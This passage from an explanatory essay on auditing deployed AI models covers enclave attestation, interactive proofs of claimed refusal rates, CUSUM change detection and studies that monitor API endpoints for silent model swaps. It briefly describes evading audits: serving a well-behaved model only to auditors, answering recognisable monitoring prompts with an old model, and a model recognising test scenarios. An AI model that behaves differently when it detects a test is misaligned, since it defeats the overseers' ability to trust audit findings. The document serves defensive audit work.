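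When the auditors recorded activations, the enclave slowed the model by 33% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% in ordinary use. The recording tool caused most of the difference. It has to switch off a shortcut that lets the processor replay a whole sequence of instructions at once, so each instruction then has to cross an encrypted link separately. In one set of measurements, a task took 0.445 seconds in ordinary service, 1.567 seconds with the recording tool, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave. An audit with activations would therefore run at about a fifth of normal speed, mostly because of the tool. That is slow but seems acceptable for a test of limited length.

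Attestation shows that the agreed program ran on the agreed files. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that this tells auditors they are testing the correct weights, but it does so only if the auditors know which weights are correct. A company could load a well-behaved model into the enclave and serve another to the public. Ruling this out would require the public service to run in attested hardware too, and to report the same digital fingerprint of its weights. The auditor also has to trust the chip's maker and anyone with physical access to the machine not to have broken its protection.

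### Checking a company's claim with a few of its own answers

In an interactive proof, a verifier with few resources questions a much more powerful prover, who may be lying, until the verifier can safely accept or reject a claim. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, September 2026) applies this to audits. The company is the prover, and the claim is an average over a set of prompts, such as the share of borderline requests that the model refuses.

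The simplest version works like a tax audit. Suppose the company claims a refusal rate of 60%.

1. The auditor picks 10,000 random prompts.
2. The company runs the model on all of them and reports for each one whether the model refused.
3. The auditor checks that the reports add up to about 60%.
4. The auditor picks 150 of the prompts at random, runs them again and compares the answers with the reports.

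If the model really refused only 58% of the 10,000 prompts, at least 200 of the reports must be false. The chance that 150 random checks miss all of them is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. An auditor working alone would need roughly 6,500 runs to tell 58% from 60% with similar confidence.

When a claim must be accurate to within g, the auditor's work grows as 1/g and the company's as 1/g². Couteau and colleagues proved that no such protocol can improve on either rate. The saving is smaller for rare behavior, which is often what a safety audit looks for. For example, an auditor working alone needs only about 500 runs to distinguish a misconduct rate of 1% from 3%, and the protocol reduces this to 150.

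The auditor still has to collect all the prompts unless both sides generate them from a shared random seed. Couteau and colleagues call this "gray-box" sampling, which adds another meaning to the term. The two sides could take the seed from a public lottery so that neither can choose a convenient one.

Honest disagreements about what counts as a refusal also weaken the proof. Couteau and colleagues have a version that allows for them, but it works only if the permitted error is more than twice the average disagreement. If two honest graders disagree on 2% of answers, the protocol can't reliably expose a claim that is off by less than 4 percentage points.

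All these protocols assume that the same model answers both the company's queries and the auditor's, and that nobody changes it in between. A company that used one well-behaved model throughout the audit would pass, even if it served a different model to the public.

| Method | What it certifies | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipse signature | These log-probabilities came from someone who has the model's output layer | The company didn't construct them, and they belong to the stated prompt |
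| Attested enclave | The agreed program ran on the agreed files | The hardware is secure, and the public gets the same files |
| Interactive proof | A stated average over certain prompts is roughly right | One unchanged model answered every query, and the prompts resemble real use |

Attestation and the proof work well together. If the model runs in an enclave, attestation can establish that the model stays the same throughout the proof, and the auditor can then rely on the proof instead of repeating every test.

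### Adding up small signs of change

Even accurate measurements describe the model only as it was on the day of the audit. Companies often update their models, so auditors need a way to detect changes with little effort.

One of the standard tools is the CUSUM test (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page described in 1954 for inspecting factory output. Suppose an auditor sends the same prompt every day and records the log-probability of one token. Let y(t) be the distance between that day's reading and its old average, in standard deviations. The auditor keeps a running sum that can't fall below zero:

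S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + y(t) − 0.5)

As long as nothing changes, y averages zero, so the sum loses 0.5 a day on average and stays near the bottom. If the model changes and y rises to an average of 1, the sum gains 0.5 a day. The auditor raises an alarm when it exceeds 5:

| Day after the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
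| Sum | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

The alarm comes on day 8, although no single reading was even two standard deviations from the old average.

If the readings are independent and normally distributed, this test takes about 10 days on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and it gives a false alarm about once in 930 days. Testing each day's reading separately, with the same rate of false alarms, would take about 52 days. Lowering the limit from 5 to 4 shortens the average delay to about 8 days but increases false alarms to about one every 340 days. To catch drops as well as rises, the auditor runs a second sum in the other direction, which doubles the number of false alarms.

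Real readings may not be independent. For example, log-probabilities vary with server load, and a busy period can affect many readings in a row. An auditor should therefore choose the limit using a long record of readings from the service itself.

### What monitors have found

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 public endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They sent the single letter "x" as the prompt and requested one token of output with its log-probabilities. In tests on open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, monitoring one endpoint would cost 14 cents a year.

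They compared each day's readings with the previous day's, though they name CUSUM as a possible improvement. They reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level, which still gave 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a one-in-three chance of changing within six months of an audit. But the rate varied a lot between providers and was zero for OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Almost all the changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can host.

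No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two of those that the researchers contacted didn't reply, and two others said they couldn't share details.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only text, because only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities. The method uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely answer. Suppose both tokens have a logit of 5, and an update raises one to 5.01. The effect on that token's probability depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. At the usual temperature of 1, the probability rises from 50% to only 50.25%, and an auditor would need about 160,000 answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001,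 it rises to 99.995%, and a few answers are enough.

When a model is equally likely to give either of two answers to a border input, three answers will all be the same a quarter of the time, so checking only one such input would give many false alarms. With five border inputs, every input gives three identical answers by chance in only about one in 1,000 checks. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, with up to five inputs each, and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found eight changes, one of which matched the public records of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

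Both methods compare an endpoint with its own past, so they wouldn't detect a provider that had used a substitute from the start. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper by TokenRhythm Technologies, tests whether a provider secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates each answer's surprise, which is higher when the copy assigns the answer a lower probability. Suppose the expected total surprise for a certain kind of answer is 120, with a standard deviation of 10. An answer that scores 155 is 3.5 standard deviations above the expected value, which suggests that another model wrote it.

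Honest providers also change the text, for example by using a different temperature or discouraging repetition. *API-TAIL* first adjusts for the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still more than 3 standard deviations more surprising than expected. With 200 requests, its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, it detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. But it almost never detected one substitute, an earlier version of the same model served by its developer with default settings, even when that version wrote a quarter of the answers.

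This test requires the weights of the advertised model, so outsiders can use it only for open models. For a closed model, the auditor would need the company to run the comparison, perhaps in an enclave.

A provider can try to hide a change by recognizing the monitoring prompts and answering them with the old model. A daily request consisting of the letter "x" is easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this trick, if discovered, would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. An auditor can change the prompts regularly, but must collect a baseline for each new prompt while the audited version is still running.

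### When a change should void a finding

These monitors can react to changes that don't matter. In one case from the 2025 study, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the system splits text into tokens. A hardware change can also set off an alarm, and the log-probability test can't distinguish it from a new model. If every alarm voided the audit, few audits would last a year, and companies would have a reason to delay useful security fixes.

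Changes in infrastructure can make a model's answers worse, though. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. When an alarm goes off, auditors should therefore ask the company about it and repeat part of the audit.

If the company has replaced the model, as Together AI did, every finding about the old model's behavior no longer applies to the service. The same should hold if a test shows that the public never used the audited model. The auditor may still have learned something about the model they tested, but a certificate for the current service would be false.

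After a smaller update, the appropriate check depends on the finding. Suppose the audit measured a misconduct rate of 2%. The auditor can rerun 400 of the test scenarios and withdraw the finding if the model misbehaves in 14 or more. An unchanged model would fail this check about 3% of the time, and a model whose rate had risen to 5% would fail it about 94% of the time. The check works only if the updated model is no better than the original at recognizing the scenarios as tests.

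A short rerun can't re-establish that a behavior is absent. If an auditor found no failures in 30,000 conversations with the old version, another 400 without a failure would support an upper limit of about 0.75% on the new version's failure rate, compared with 0.01% for the old one. A search for backdoors has the same problem, because even a small amount of fine-tuning could add one. Such findings should lapse whenever the company changes the weights, unless it can show that the change couldn't have introduced the behavior.

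Findings from activations are just as fragile, because further training can change what a pattern of activations represents. The auditor therefore has to recalibrate a deception probe after such training before relying on it. But if an audit showed that a model could help design a pathogen, a small update is a poor reason to drop the warning. The company should have to show that the model has lost the ability, and showing that it now tends to refuse wouldn't be enough.

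If the company won't explain a confirmed change, the auditor can't tell which of these cases applies. The safest course is to suspend every reassuring finding until the company explains the change or the auditor repeats the tests. An audit agreement could require this, along with advance notice of updates and continued access to the audited version for comparison.
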